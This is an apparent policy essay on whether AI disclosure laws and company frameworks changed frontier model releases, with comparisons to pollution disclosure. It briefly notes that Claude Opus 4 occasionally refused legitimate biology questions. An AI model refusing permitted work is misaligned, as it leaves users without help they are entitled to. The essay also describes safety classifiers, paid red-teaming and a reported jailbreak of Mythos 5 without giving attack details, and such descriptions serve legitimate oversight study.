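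The difference matters at a company like Birch. Its leaders followed its framework when they approved the launch on day 52, so its tester has no breach to report. The tester can still write to the Attorney General or a federal authority about the danger, and Birch is not allowed to punish the tester for it. But LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The letter might lead to a difficult phone call, and Birch could still launch on day 60.

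A contractor who ran the same test would be less protected, because California's protections cover only employees. LawAI notes that frontier companies often use contractors for adversarial testing and safety evaluations. People at outside evaluation firms get no protection either. SB 53 also doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even when danger is imminent, which discourages people from using the quickest way to get a finding to customers.

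The size of the danger can also prevent a report. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and comes from a risk large enough to count as catastrophic. An employee who feared 40 deaths and little property damage would have no right under this provision to report it. Few testers could say with confidence whether a possible attack would kill more or fewer than 50 people.

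The law is fairly favorable to employees who face retaliation. Once an employee shows that their report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the state's fine for retaliation is capped at $10,000. LawAI thinks a suit for damages could deter companies more than the fine does, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law's failure to provide for compensatory and punitive damages will cause litigation over what an employee can recover.

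Earlier drafts of the bill's whistleblower protections covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed them, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower text as a balance between protecting the public and protecting companies' trade secrets. The newspaper reads the final law as protecting most reports only after somebody has been hurt. That reading seems too strict, since the text covers a danger arising from a *foreseeable* catastrophic risk. The newspaper's complaint that the law protects too few people is fair, though. New York relies on its general whistleblower law, which LawAI considers broader because it covers contractors and dangers to a single person.

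The best-known insider warnings came before any of this. William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, and that June he and twelve others published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. The letter helped put whistleblowers on the legislative agenda, but it isn't evidence that a staff report delayed a model. Such evidence would have to show that someone made a report before a launch and that a change followed. The Attorney General's anonymised yearly summaries may give the number of reports without showing whether any led to a change.

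### The Toxics Release Inventory

Regulation by publicity has a much longer record in pollution control. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. As Bui (2005) explains in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a manufacturing plant with at least ten full-time employees must report how much of each listed chemical it releases, if it makes or uses more than a threshold amount. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts the figures in a public database. The law requires plants to report their releases but does not limit them.

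Reported releases then fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA called the programme one of the country's most cost-effective tools for protecting health and the environment. If publicity alone caused that fall, SB 53 looks much more promising.

The usual explanation comes from two studies. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, asked whether the first pollution figures, published in June 1989, were news to journalists and investors. Print journalists were more likely to write about a company the higher its figures were. To measure investors' response, Hamilton used an *event study*, which estimates the effect of news on a share as the difference between its actual price change that day and the change predicted from the wider market. Companies that reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures came out.

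Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell furthest on the day of publication later cut their emissions more than other companies in the same industry. They considered this consistent with the view that financial markets give companies a strong reason to change.

Other pressures may have helped. Mark Cohen, who co-wrote that study, reports in his 2001 review, *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, that environmental managers told him they watched their competitors' figures closely to see who was leading and who was lagging. He also cites a study that found larger reductions in states where more people belonged to environmental organisations.

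### Whether publicity caused the fall

Nobody measured toxic releases before the Inventory began, so there is no earlier trend to compare the decline with, and factories might already have been getting cleaner. Bui also found a statistical flaw in the event studies, which treated companies' losses in value as independent. All the companies received their news on the same date, so something else that day, such as a change in energy prices, could have moved their values together. Treating the losses as independent made the results look more certain than they were.

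She then looked at petroleum refineries, which use stable technology and made some of the steepest reductions. She linked each refinery's reported releases to census data on its production, its spending on pollution control and the rules it faced. Refineries had become substantially cleaner, but largely as a by-product of ordinary regulation of other air pollutants. With the event-study flaw corrected, oil companies' share prices showed almost no significant reaction to the Inventory.

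Bui thought disclosure most likely worked through state and local governments, which used the data to write stricter rules. Refineries in states with specific goals for cutting toxic releases polluted less for their size than refineries elsewhere.

The influence of neighbours was less clear. In an earlier paper, *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, Bui and Christopher Mayer tested whether house prices in Massachusetts responded to the published figures. If buyers had learned something alarming, houses near the worst plants should have lost value. They found no significant effect.

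Some of the reported fall in emissions may not be real. A plant that uses slightly less than the threshold amount of a chemical can stop reporting its emissions, even though they continue. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Ranking plants by their reported releases also put them in the wrong quarter of the list up to 45 percent of the time.

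Konar and Cohen's result raises a similar worry. The figures for 1987, the first year of reporting, were notoriously unreliable. A company that overstated its releases that year might have seen its share price fall and then "reduced" its emissions by filling in the form correctly. Real reductions surely happened too, but a comparison that starts from overstated figures will exaggerate them.

Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2008), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, compared states that merely redistributed data on chemical releases with states that processed it. Redistribution lowered the pounds of chemicals released but did little for health risks, presumably because a pound of a mild chemical counts the same as a pound of a dangerous one. Processing the data reduced health risks significantly.

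The most encouraging result comes from drinking water. Amendments to federal law in 1996 required water suppliers to send customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003 and found that the larger utilities, which had to mail the report directly to customers, cut their violations by 30 to 44 percent. Because the violations were of existing legal limits, the reports gave customers something definite to complain about. Frontier AI has few such standards.

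Cohen warned against assuming that one programme's success will carry over to another unless people understand how the first one worked. A factory reports the same chemicals to the Inventory every year, whereas a developer covered by the AI laws can change its tests between models, so a reader can't easily tell whether a lower score means a safer model. Khanna and colleagues, whose 1998 work on the chemical industry Bui summarises, thought investors needed several years of comparable figures to judge a company. The standard event study also needs a share price, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had when it released the models below.

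The AI laws are better timed to change company decisions than the EPA's pollution disclosures. Cohen noted that the EPA could take 18 months to publish its figures, which described past pollution and not what a company would do next. A transparency report has to come out by release day and concerns harm that hasn't happened yet, so executives who fear the reaction to it can still alter the launch.

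### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with safeguards it had never used before. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties stricter protection, then called AI Safety Level 3, to a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the stricter level.

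Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new Claude model without having found that the model was dangerous. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic could relax the protections if further tests cleared the model.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the safeguards the company added for Opus 4. Separate AI models called classifiers scanned questions and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of weapons help. Anthropic paid outsiders to find ways past the classifiers and monitored for successful attacks. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave its secure systems, because a thief would need to move a very large file. Anthropic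 still released Opus 4, but the model occasionally refused legitimate biology questions.

A risk finding, or at least an unresolved doubt, therefore changed what Anthropic released. No frontier AI law was in force at the time. Anthropic knew that European rules were coming, but it had adopted its policy in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act.

Anthropic's own public promise did put some pressure on the company. Its policy required the stricter level of safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Under that wording, the safeguards seem to have become compulsory once there was serious doubt, although Anthropic called its decision proactive. If it had released Opus 4 without them, critics could easily have accused it of breaking its word, because the policy was on its website.

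### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The agent could browse the web and run commands on a computer for its user. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports that OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and switched on the safeguards for that level. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and described the label as a precaution.

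The test scores don't fully explain the decision. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* observes that the agent performed about as well as earlier OpenAI models such as o3 on tests of dangerous abilities. But OpenAI changed its argument for safety. It had maintained that its models lacked dangerous abilities, and now it relied on its safeguards to keep a possibly dangerous model safe. That argument is harder to defend, because outsiders can attack the safeguards and publish what they find.

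The decision again followed the company's own policy. OpenAI had published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April, three months before the launch and before any frontier AI law applied. It then released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's duties began, and gave the version that reasons at length the same High label, for the same reason and in nearly the same words. If the start of the EU duties had changed OpenAI's thinking, one might expect some sign of it in the documents for the two releases, but the releases were only three weeks apart and OpenAI had been preparing for the law for months.

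OpenAI has since extended the label to lighter models. In 2026 GPT-5.5 Instant became the first of its quick-response models to count as High in both cybersecurity and biology. By then SB 53 had made frameworks enforceable, and the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of neglecting its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. Either could have made the company more careful, but the simpler explanation is that small models had become as capable as the previous year's large ones.

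### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case of a finding that restricted a release came in April 2026. Anthropic's tests indicated that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore limited the model to a small number of partners, who would use it to find and repair weaknesses. For the first time, it published a full system card for a model that most customers couldn't buy.

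SB 53 had been in force for three months and probably required Anthropic to publish something, because its partners were using the model to secure their networks, not just evaluating it. But neither the law nor Anthropic's own policy required it to restrict the release. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, so its policy would have allowed it to sell the model to everyone.

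The company's explanation is believable, since general access would have given attackers a supply of unpatched flaws. A limited release can also suit a company that is short of computing capacity, and it doesn't hurt a model's reputation. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compared the decision with OpenAI's choice to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 and judged the danger far more concrete this time. The GPT-2 episode also shows that companies were delaying models over possible misuse years before anyone regulated them.

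SB 53 might have influenced an earlier and less public decision, whether to use the model widely inside the company, which the law requires a developer's framework to address. In February, less than two months after that duty began, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of an early version of Mythos Preview before letting its staff use it widely, something it had not done with any previous model. Staff got access on 24 February, at least five weeks before the announcement. Anthropic said the review was to make sure that the model wouldn't damage internal systems, and didn't mention the law. The timing is consistent with the law having influenced the review, but doesn't prove that it did.

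Other details suggest that Anthropic keeps its legal duties apart from its voluntary ones. It calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary framework" and refers, for regulatory purposes, to a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. In February it had also replaced the voluntary policy with a version that no longer sorts models into AI Safety Levels and puts more weight on an overall judgment of risk. A company might make this change because it feared being sued for breaking a precise promise. It might also do so because its models had become too capable for the old tests, and Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that its assessments increasingly depend on subjective judgment.

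The British government responded quickly when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos* recounts that the UK's AI Security Institute published its own tests of the model within six days. Two days later the government wrote to business leaders. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the Institute's simulated attack on a company network. British officials learned of the danger in time to prepare for it, although no British law had compelled the disclosure.

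### The shutdown in June 2026

Anthropic applied what it learned from Mythos Preview to its next model, which it released in two versions. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and reserved Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, for trusted partners. This let ordinary customers use the model's other abilities immediately.

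It held only briefly. When the Commerce Department's order about foreign nationals arrived on 12 June, Anthropic disabled both versions for all customers because it couldn't otherwise be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), it reportedly came after Amazon told the administration about a *jailbreak* of Mythos 5, a way around the model's safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, in a notice that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

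If RANE's account is right, a risk finding took a leading model off the market for almost three weeks, a larger effect than any attributed to SB 53. But the finding came from another company, went privately to officials without public involvement, and had an effect because export law let those officials give an order. A disclosure law might have revealed the same weakness, since Anthropic has to summarise its assessments, but California's officials could not have acted on it in the same way.

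### Delayed releases in Europe

Some AI models have arrived in Europe late or not at all, and people often cite this as evidence that regulation holds models back. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, tested that claim. John Lidiard and three co-authors collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. They compared each model's availability in the EU and the UK with its availability in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

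In the study, 11 percent of releases were late or missing in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Those shares equal roughly 41 and 26 releases, so the study's total of 68 cases seems to count a model twice if it was late or missing in both places. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26 percent in the EU. The best model available at the time was seldom affected. The one notable exception was Claude 3 Opus, which reached European users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late, although developers there could build on it from the start.

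The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. The main cause was data protection law, especially its restrictions on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video had more trouble than text models. In nine cases the main reason was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delay.

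Lidiard was firmer when he told Euronews (2026) that European regulation, primarily the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had led companies to delay or withhold models. His study stated this result only "tentatively", and that caution is better justified because companies rarely publish their reasons and may prefer to blame a regulator for a product that wasn't ready.

This is still decent evidence that law can change a release decision, but the GDPR is a different kind of law from a disclosure law. It restricts what companies may do with personal data, regulators can order them to stop, and fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover. It also requires an assessment before especially risky uses of data, so assessments may account for some of the delays. But the obstacle GovAI emphasises is whether a company may train on the data at all.

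*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) found no evidence that the AI Act delayed releases, but it cautions that this was a limited test. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and enforcement began after the study ended. The study also measures delay relative to the United States, so it would miss a law that made a company postpone a launch everywhere at once, as SB 53 or the EU Code of Practice might well do.

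The study found no delays in reaching Europe among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. The restrictions in that period were programmes such as Mythos Preview, which limited access to selected partners in every region. GovAI suggests that American national security decisions may now hinder European access more than European regulation does.

### Reporting before and after the laws

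Disclosure laws should first change what developers disclose, whether or not they change releases. In 2025, developers released several important models without a timely safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. The legislature had this kind of unevenness in mind when it wrote in SB 53 that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

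| Model | Release | Safety report | Frontier AI duties in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | About three weeks later | None |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No system card | None |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | At release | None |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | The next month | None |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | At release | EU, without enforcement |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | At release | EU, without enforcement, and California |
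| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At the limited release | California, and the EU if offered there |

The apparent improvement is weak evidence. Three of the 2025 models are in the table because their reports were late or missing. The later models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which usually published a system card with a major model before any law required one, and did so on time for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. A fair test would count the days between release and report for every release by every large developer in the year before and the year after January 2026. GovAI's list of 375 releases already has many of the dates.

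SB 53 might not have caught all three of the 2025 lapses. Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental and might have claimed SB 53's exemption for evaluation, though that is a hard argument to make about a model open to the public. GPT-4.1 would have needed a report if it was a new frontier model, whatever OpenAI called it, but that depends on how much computing power went into training it, which OpenAI hasn't published. As of January 2026, LawAI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers and only OpenAI as a large one. If xAI's revenue was too low for it to count as large, SB 53 would have required only the short report for Grok 4, without a risk assessment.

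LawAI's list implies that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a missing report breaks the law or was never required, because companies seldom disclose how much computing power they use. Bennear had the same difficulty with factories that dropped below the reporting threshold.

Even with a complete count, it would be hard to tell which changes the laws caused. Companies had voluntary frameworks before the laws took effect, so a report published in 2026 may only continue an existing practice. The European and Californian duties then began five months apart, and developers could anticipate both. Companies generally write one system card for the whole world, so there is no comparison group of similar releases unaffected by the laws. Models also became much more capable over the same months, which would have triggered more safeguards under the voluntary policies anyway.

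The contents of the reports may be more revealing than their dates, because habit would not easily explain why a company began to include an item only after a law required it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers in four areas: cyber, loss of control, CBRN weapons and harmful manipulation. The EU Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess the same four risks. Anthropic had tested for some of them long before, but harmful manipulation is a less obvious choice for a company whose own policy concentrates on catastrophe, and the Code may be the reason it was included. If so, the law had a small effect on what Anthropic tested. But the finding that led Anthropic to restrict access to the model was about hacking, which it would have tested for in any case.
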